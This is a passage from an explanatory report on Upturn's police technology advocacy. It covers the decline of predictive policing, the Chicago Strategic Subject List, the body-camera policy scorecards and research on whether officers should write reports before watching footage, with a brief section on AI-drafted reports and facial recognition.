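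Plainfield's police, who paid $20,500 for the first year, said they hadn't used the forecasts to direct patrols. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, told The Markup that they never passed the forecasts on to individual officers and didn't need to pay for software to learn that a shopping plaza had shoplifters. In Los Angeles, the police commission's inspector general found that officers spent less than a minute at most of the forecast boxes they visited.

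The Markup's findings weaken Robinson's claim that police consistently responded to forecasts with more enforcement. The Markup asked all 38 departments about arrests resulting from a forecast, and none could identify one. Among the 11 that supplied arrest records, it found no strong link between forecasts and arrests. Departments may have had reasons not to look hard for such arrests, and most refused to release records that would settle the matter. Still, forecasts that officers ignore can't start a feedback loop or prevent burglaries.

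### Opening up Chicago's list

Police paid more attention to people on Chicago's Strategic Subject List. In late 2013 a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, to warn him not to commit any more crimes. Lum and Isaac open their paper with his case. For years, nobody outside the department could say how many others had scores or why.

In 2017, the Chicago Sun-Times won the release of the scores from Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, with the names removed. Posadas (2017) analyzed them for Upturn in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?* She found almost 400,000 people on the list, almost 290,000 of them marked for more scrutiny because they scored above 250. The police department had about 12,000 officers. Of the roughly 127,500 people on the list who had never been arrested or shot, about 90,000 were above the cutoff.

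Posadas found that age accounted for roughly 89 percent of the variation in scores. Younger people scored higher, which mostly restates the familiar finding that people grow out of crime. This is a strong criticism of a system that cost millions of dollars, but it applies to the list as a whole, and the highest scores may have worked differently. South Side Weekly reported on people with the maximum score of 500 who had never been shot or arrested for a violent or gun crime. According to the summary of that reporting in View From The Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, the department adjusted scores in a second step based on a person's associates, including people arrested with them. Posadas had no data on that step and thought the department had dropped social networks from the model.

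She also presents as a failure a New York Times finding that the 1,400 people with the highest scores were involved in less than 20 percent of the city's gun violence in 2016. But 1,400 people are about one in 2,000 Chicagoans, so if the true share was anywhere near 20 percent, the top of the list identified people at extremely high risk. The problem was the department's cutoff, which was so low that the list also included hundreds of thousands of others.

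Chicago's Strategic Subject List program ended in 2019, according to the city's data page for the list. The R Street Institute reports that the city's inspector general had criticized the program for unreliable scores, poor training and attaching consequences to arrests that never led to a conviction.

### Where predictive policing stands in 2026

Most of the programs that made predictive policing famous are gone. Los Angeles shut down its person-based program in 2019 and dropped PredPol in 2020. Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol was founded, banned predictive policing the same year. Eleven of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021 had stopped using PredPol. The company renamed itself Geolitica that year and closed at the end of 2023.

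Geolitica's customers moved to SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, which also hired Geolitica's engineers. SoundThinking told The Markup that it hadn't bought the crime-prediction code. But it had already acquired HunchLab, another forecasting product, in 2018, and it sells its own software for directing patrols. The R Street Institute describes a wider shift in which companies fold prediction into products they market as "data fusion" or "real-time intelligence." Upturn's 2016 survey would be hard to repeat now because a department can have forecasting software without having bought a product labeled as such.

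Federal agencies are also using person-based prediction. In September 2026, 404 Media reported, in findings relayed by Techdirt's predictive policing coverage, that secretive Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, who then stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Upturn's main argument about data wouldn't apply to bank records, because they don't reflect where police have patrolled, but the 17 groups' objection to computer-driven hunches applies directly.

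Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast criminal behavior by profiling individuals, a rule aimed at predictions about people rather than places. The United States has no equivalent national ban, and the R Street Institute notes that courts are only beginning to consider whether a forecast can help justify a police stop. Lawsuits have ended some programs. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used an algorithm to choose residents, including minors, for repeated visits by deputies. In 2024, the office paid $105,000 to four of those residents, admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, and agreed never to run such a program again.

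Some cities have adopted versions of Upturn's recommendation that the public approve a system before police deploy it. Urbana, Illinois, began requiring a council vote on new police technology and databases in August 2026, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. Boston has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2021, but according to Miller (2026), in *Councillors to push for tougher rule on police use of surveillance tech*, its police repeatedly acquired and used tools without asking. In September, all but one of the city's councillors backed a tougher version of the rule.

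Predictive policing still has defenders. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets and limited government, rates it "adopt with caution." It is most positive about risk terrain modeling, which maps features such as liquor stores and vacant lots to explain why crime happens in a place. In Newark, New Jersey, the method linked many assaults to vacant lots, and a housing group used the results to decide which lots to build on first. The institute also cites participants in a 2025 National Academies workshop, who emphasized that accurate predictions are useful only if police respond to them well. RAND's researchers had drawn the same lesson in Chicago.

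The institute's conditions for using the software include independent validation, transparency and audits for bias, which is much the same as what the 17 groups asked for in 2016. Independent evidence is still scarce. A 2024 review of place-based prediction screened 161 studies and found six that met its strictest standard.

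## The body-camera scorecard and the case for writing reports before watching footage

In May 2015, 34 organizations, including the NAACP and the ACLU, endorsed *Civil Rights Principles on Body Worn Cameras*, a list of five demands that Upturn had coordinated. The organizations asked police departments to write camera policies in public, limit what police may use footage for, set clear rules on recording and storage, and share footage with people who have a stake in it. They also asked departments to stop officers from watching footage before filing their reports.

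The groups feared that cameras could increase surveillance of Black and Latino neighborhoods. They worried about facial recognition because police would wear most of the cameras in places that were already heavily patrolled, and could use it to identify far more people there than elsewhere.

### Eight criteria and three marks

The Leadership Conference and Upturn's *Police Body Worn Cameras* (2015) turned the principles into eight criteria for rating a department's written policy. A policy gets a green check if it fully meets a criterion, a yellow circle if it partly does, and a red X if it doesn't address the issue or contradicts the principles. For example, a department that must delete unflagged footage within six months gets a green check, one with a later deadline gets a yellow circle, and one with no deletion rule gets a red X. If a department hasn't released its policy, the scorecard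 shows a question mark instead.

The New York police policy in the 2015 edition dates from December 2014. These are the marks it should get under the published rules:

| Criterion | What a green check requires | New York's policy | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy available | Current policy is easy to find on the department's website | Available only from other sources | Red |
| Officer discretion | Clear list of when to record, and concrete reasons for any failure to do so | Has both | Green |
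| Personal privacy | Informed consent from vulnerable people, such as victims of sex crimes | Victims and witnesses can ask not to be recorded if the situation is calm | Green or yellow |
| Officer review | Officers write a first report before watching, in every incident | Officers may watch before an interview or testimony | Red |
| Footage retention | Deletion of unflagged footage within six months | Deletion after one year | Yellow |
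| Footage misuse | Bans on tampering and unauthorized access, and a log or audit of all access | Has the bans but no log | Yellow |
| Footage access | People who file complaints can see all relevant footage | No explanation | Unclear |
| Biometric use | Sharp limits on facial recognition and similar tools | No limits | Red |

The privacy mark depends on whether a right to opt out counts as informed consent. The entry on footage access just repeats the paragraph about tampering, apparently by mistake.

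Small differences in a policy's wording can change its mark. Chicago's policy banned unauthorized copying and noted that the system tracked all access to footage, but it didn't expressly ban altering or deleting video. Under the scorecard's rules, it gets a red X for misuse, while New York's, with two bans but no access log, gets a yellow circle. A record of who opened each file may protect footage better than a rule against editing it.

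The scorecard rates written policies, and the Leadership Conference and Upturn warned that a good policy is worth little if a department doesn't follow it. The scorecard also leaves out one of the coalition's main demands, that police give the press and public footage of any use of force on request. A department could earn eight green checks and still withhold every shooting video from the public. Upturn's later *What Happens to Body Cam Footage After Fatal Police Shootings* used news reports about deaths in 2017 to check whether the public had seen the video. Upturn wrote there that it had so far found little sign that cameras made police conduct more transparent.

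### What changed between editions

The first edition covered the 15 largest departments that had cameras or would soon get them. Upturn and the Leadership Conference picked another 10 because of federal grants, recent incidents or promising policies. The later editions also included both large departments and others chosen for such reasons, so their percentages aren't representative of American police as a whole.

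The table uses the findings the groups highlighted in each edition, including those in the Leadership Conference's *Scorecard of 50 Local Police Body Camera Programs Shows Nationwide Failure* and *Updated Scorecard and New Report Examine Local Police Body Camera Programs*. A dash means the groups highlighted no figure.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments rated | 25 | 50 | 75 |
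| Give complainants or recorded people access to footage | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Limit facial recognition | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Restrict officers' review in some incidents | – | 6 | 13 |
| Require a report before review in every incident | – | 0 | 0 |

No department met all eight criteria in 2016, and only 13 fully met more than two. In 2017, only 11 of the 75 departments deleted unneeded footage within six months. The 2017 announcement also compared 51 departments with their previous marks. It found that 26 had the same marks, 18 had improved slightly and 7 had become worse. (The 2016 announcement listed 50 departments, and the missing one is probably Atlanta, which appears in the 2015 and 2017 lists.)

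The 2015 results also differ between versions. The Leadership Conference's *Scorecard Evaluates Safeguards for Body Camera Programs in 25 Police Departments* (2015), the launch press release, listed Philadelphia, Detroit, San Antonio and Albuquerque as having no public policy. It gave Atlanta and Ferguson the lowest mark on every criterion. Version 1.02 of the scorecard, from the same month, drops Albuquerque from the first list and Atlanta from the second. The groups had invited readers to report outdated entries, so these changes may be corrections.

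Press coverage mostly repeated the findings. Gizmodo's *New Study Finds ‘Nationwide Failure’ of Body Camera Policies* took its headline from the groups' own description. Route Fifty's *Updated Body Camera Policy Scorecard Shows Very Little Progress Being Made* (2017) was more useful to local readers because it named the seven departments with lower marks, including Chicago, Houston and Minneapolis, and reported that Baltimore had improved on four criteria. The libertarian magazine Reason connected the 2016 edition to research suggesting that cameras reduce force only when officers have little choice about recording. That research supports the scorecard's criterion on officer discretion. But according to Anderson, Jones and Strange (2025), in *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports*, the wider research shows no consistent improvement in use of force, pedestrian stops or arrests.

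The Bureau of Justice Assistance, the Justice Department office that funds local cameras, put the 2015 and 2016 editions of the scorecard on its website. This made them easy for police chiefs to find, but it wasn't an endorsement. The bureau's contractors rated grant recipients' policies with their own scorecard, which CNA's *Key Trends in BWC Policy and Practice* (2018) describes as measuring how comprehensive a policy is.

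Limits on facial recognition may be the scorecard's clearest success, though its influence is uncertain. Only Baltimore had such limits in the 2015 edition. In 2016, the Leadership Conference announced that Baltimore County, Boston, Cincinnati, Montgomery County in Maryland, and Parker in Colorado had "followed suit" because of civil rights groups' concerns. But the groups had rated only Parker in 2015. The other four may have copied the Baltimore wording that the scorecard recommended or adopted their limits independently.

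The scorecard was also one of several efforts to pressure departments. MediaJustice, which promoted it, hoped that local advocates would use its examples to demand changes. Upturn and its allies formally objected to a camera policy that New York's police had proposed. If a department changed its rules afterward, we can't tell from the timing alone which effort worked.

### The argument for clean reporting

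The third scorecard and *The Illusion of Accuracy* came out together on November 14, 2017 (Rankin, 2017, *Police Need More Transparent Body-Worn Camera Footage Policies*). Yu and Bogen criticized unrestricted footage review, which lets officers watch footage at any time, including before they write their first report. Most major departments with cameras allowed this.

They argued first that footage can mislead. One example is the arrest of Derrick Price in Marion County, Florida. As the ACLU describes it, a nearby surveillance camera recorded Price putting his hands in the air and lying spread-eagled on the pavement before any sheriff's deputy reached him. Deputies beat him anyway, and the body camera recorded a confusing scuffle in which they shouted at him to stop resisting. If that had been the only video, a report describing a struggle would have seemed to match it. Price's case is good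 evidence against treating body camera footage as the whole truth, but weaker evidence about when officers should watch it, because a deputy can also write a false report from memory.

Yu and Bogen's second argument was that watching the footage first destroys evidence. An officer's memory and a camera are two sources, each with its own gaps. Pezdek (2023), in *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, told San Francisco's police that once officers have seen the footage, only one source is left. This matters most after a shooting. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. If the video shows a gun that the officer didn't notice at the time, an officer who has watched it could honestly come to remember seeing the gun, or could falsely give it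 as the reason for firing.

Under Upturn's solution, clean reporting, an officer writes a first report from memory, then watches the footage and adds a supplement. Suppose an officer remembers firing three shots and the video shows six. The first report would give three, and the supplement would correct it. If the officer watched the video first, the only report would give six, and investigators would never learn that the officer had lost count. Yu compared clean reporting to the way detectives usually treat eyewitnesses, asking for their account before showing them any footage.

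Memory research gives the rule some support. The Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident*, a study that President Biden ordered in 2022, describes three effects. People absorb details they learn after an event into their memory of it. Recalling some parts of an event can make other parts harder to recall, so a video of a suspect's face might weaken an officer's memory of a car outside the frame. People also try less hard to remember things they expect to look up later. This last effect doesn't help Upturn's case much, because an officer who relies on the camera will have a poorer memory whether they watch the footage before or after writing the report.

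### The police case and the experiments

In 2014, the Police Executive Research Forum, an association of police leaders, made the standard case for letting officers watch footage before writing their reports. It argued that stress distorts memory, that video is often more accurate, and that unintentional mismatches between a report and a video could damage a prosecution or an officer's reputation. Arif Alikhan, a former Los Angeles police official, compared watching footage to other ways investigators help people remember, such as returning to the scene.

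Upturn answered that the supplement lets officers correct mistakes without losing their first account. It also argued that clean reporting protects officers, because investigators could judge them on what they perceived at the time rather than on everything the camera recorded.

Most of the experiments in the Justice Department's study found that watching footage improves reports. In one, 11 officers wrote reports after a use-of-force exercise and then revised them after watching their video. They corrected every error, including an average of 5.4 moderate errors per officer. A trial with 362 police recruits also found fewer factual errors after they reviewed footage. But a study of 51 officers found no significant difference in accuracy, although officers who watched the footage before writing gave more detail.

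These results are compatible with clean reporting, which also lets officers watch the footage, and the 11 officers followed its two steps. An experiment with 102 Dutch officers tested whether the order matters. They answered a staged emergency call in pairs, with one camera per pair. One officer in each pair watched the video before writing, while the other wrote first, then watched it and revised the report. The first drafts were about as detailed and accurate as the reports by officers who had watched first, and revision improved them significantly. On this evidence, writing first doesn't make the final report worse, and it preserves the officer's original account.

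In one experiment, students wore cameras during a staged crime. Watching the video made their accounts more accurate, but they also left out correct details that the camera had missed. Pezdek and two colleagues tested 61 officers in a shooting simulator. Watching the video generally made the officers' memories more accurate, but it also led them to drop more of what they had first recalled and add more new information. The Justice Department called these results "definitive" but noted that this was the only study to test officers' memory directly. The study also relied on a simulator, which is much less frightening than a real shooting.

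Clean reporting has practical risks that these experiments didn't measure. Participants in the Justice Department's discussions warned that officers who fear their reports won't match the footage may write vague first reports. Some might even avoid turning on their cameras. One former police official's agency waited until officers had slept twice before taking their statements, but the Justice Department had earlier criticized Portland, Oregon, for a 48-hour delay.

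### Rules after shootings and rules for everything else

Many departments have moved toward Upturn's position on the most serious incidents. In the police leaders' association's 2023 survey, 56 percent of 156 agencies let officers watch footage before giving a statement about a critical incident such as a shooting, down from about 92 percent. The drop is probably real but hard to measure, because the two groups of agencies weren't identical and the Justice Department's study dates the earlier figure inconsistently, to a decade before the survey in some passages and to a 2019 review in another. The association reversed its 2014 advice and now recommends interviewing officers about what they perceived before showing them the video. The Major Cities Chiefs Association still recommended watching first in May 2024.

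The practice for routine reports has hardly changed. Among agencies that first received federal camera money in 2020, 95 percent let officers watch footage for routine purposes, the same share as in the 2015 group. Upturn wanted officers to write an initial report before watching footage of any incident, and no department on its scorecard required this.

State law can also take the decision away from the police. A 2015 Illinois law let officers watch footage before writing their reports, but in 2021 the state banned this for shootings, other serious uses of force and misconduct complaints. A 2017 Florida law requires departments to let officers watch footage before writing any report. Seven of the 75 departments on the 2017 scorecard were in Florida, so they couldn't get even a yellow circle for officer review.

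In *Write Before You Watch* (2024), the law professor Hillary Farber argued that the reasons for writing first after a shooting apply to all incidents. Memory works the same way in a drug arrest, and the legality of a search can depend on what an officer saw beforehand. Prosecutors may also prefer a report that matches the video, but then the defendant can't compare two independent accounts. The argument is strong for arrests and searches but less convincing for a report on a stolen bicycle, where a second round of writing would take time and probably reveal little.

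In a study, the Justice Department concluded that research doesn't support a total ban on officers viewing their footage. It then listed as "best practices" both having officers write their reports before watching and always letting them watch first. Police departments can cite the study in support of either policy. The Justice Department has since archived it.

### How the public reacts to a mismatch

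Police are right to worry about inconsistencies between their reports and the video, according to two experiments by Anderson and colleagues with 1,580 Americans. In the first, 1,372 people read a report by an officer who had shot a man in the leg, believing he had a knife. Some participants learned that the video showed a knife, and others that it didn't. About 18 percent of the first group thought a court should find the officer guilty, compared with 46 percent of the second. Trust in the report also fell when it didn't match the video.

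In the second experiment, 208 people watched real but ambiguous footage of an officer hitting a man with a baton. A mismatch again reduced trust in the report, but it had no significant effect on whether people wanted to charge or convict the officer. In both experiments, the most common explanation was that the officer had thought he saw a knife. About one in five people thought he had most likely lied.

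The experiments also varied when the officer watched the footage. People considered it more reasonable to write the report first. In the first experiment, they rated writing first 6.08 out of 7 on average and watching first 4.22. But the order didn't affect how much they trusted the officer, which counts against Farber's argument that watching first undermines public confidence in officers' honesty.

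Anderson and colleagues still oppose letting officers watch footage before writing their reports, and want courts to teach jurors why honest accounts can differ from video. Their results probably overstate how much trust officers would lose under clean reporting, because the mismatch concerned the officer's whole reason for using force and participants never saw a supplement explaining it. An officer who has already acknowledged the mistake in writing might lose less trust, but the experiments didn't test that.

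### AI-drafted reports and facial recognition

Anderson and colleagues describe police agencies using AI tools to write first drafts of reports from body-camera audio. One such tool is Draft One from Axon, which also makes the cameras. They knew of only one independent, peer-reviewed test, which found that the software didn't save officers time. Its effects on officers' memories and on public trust are still unknown.

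These tools create a loophole in the scorecard's rule on officer review, because a department could forbid officers to watch footage before reporting and still give them a draft based on the same recording. Officers would then read an account of what the camera recorded before writing their own, which is what Upturn wanted to prevent. The draft would also miss anything silent, such as a hand moving toward a waistband, and background noise can cause errors. Blackstonian's *The problem with police body cameras* recounts a Utah case in which the software reportedly wrote that an officer had turned into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing nearby. An officer would catch that mistake but might miss a more plausible one. Clean reporting could still work if officers wrote or dictated their own account first and used the AI draft only for the supplement.

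The rule on facial recognition covers both police searching stored video for a suspect after a crime and a camera checking the faces of passersby against a watch list as an officer walks down the street. Upturn objected to the second use, real-time face recognition on body cameras, in a letter to Axon's AI ethics board.

Live matching could help police find a dangerous fugitive, but could also produce many false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a camera scans 1,000 faces in a shift, and one belongs to a wanted person. If the software recognizes that person 90 percent of the time and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, more than half of its alerts will be wrong. A neighborhood with four times as many officers wearing such cameras would get about four times as many false alerts, even if the software were equally accurate for every race.

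Upturn's scorecard rated only local police body-camera policies. Anderson and colleagues noted that by 2025, body cameras had also spread to prison staff and federal immigration officers.
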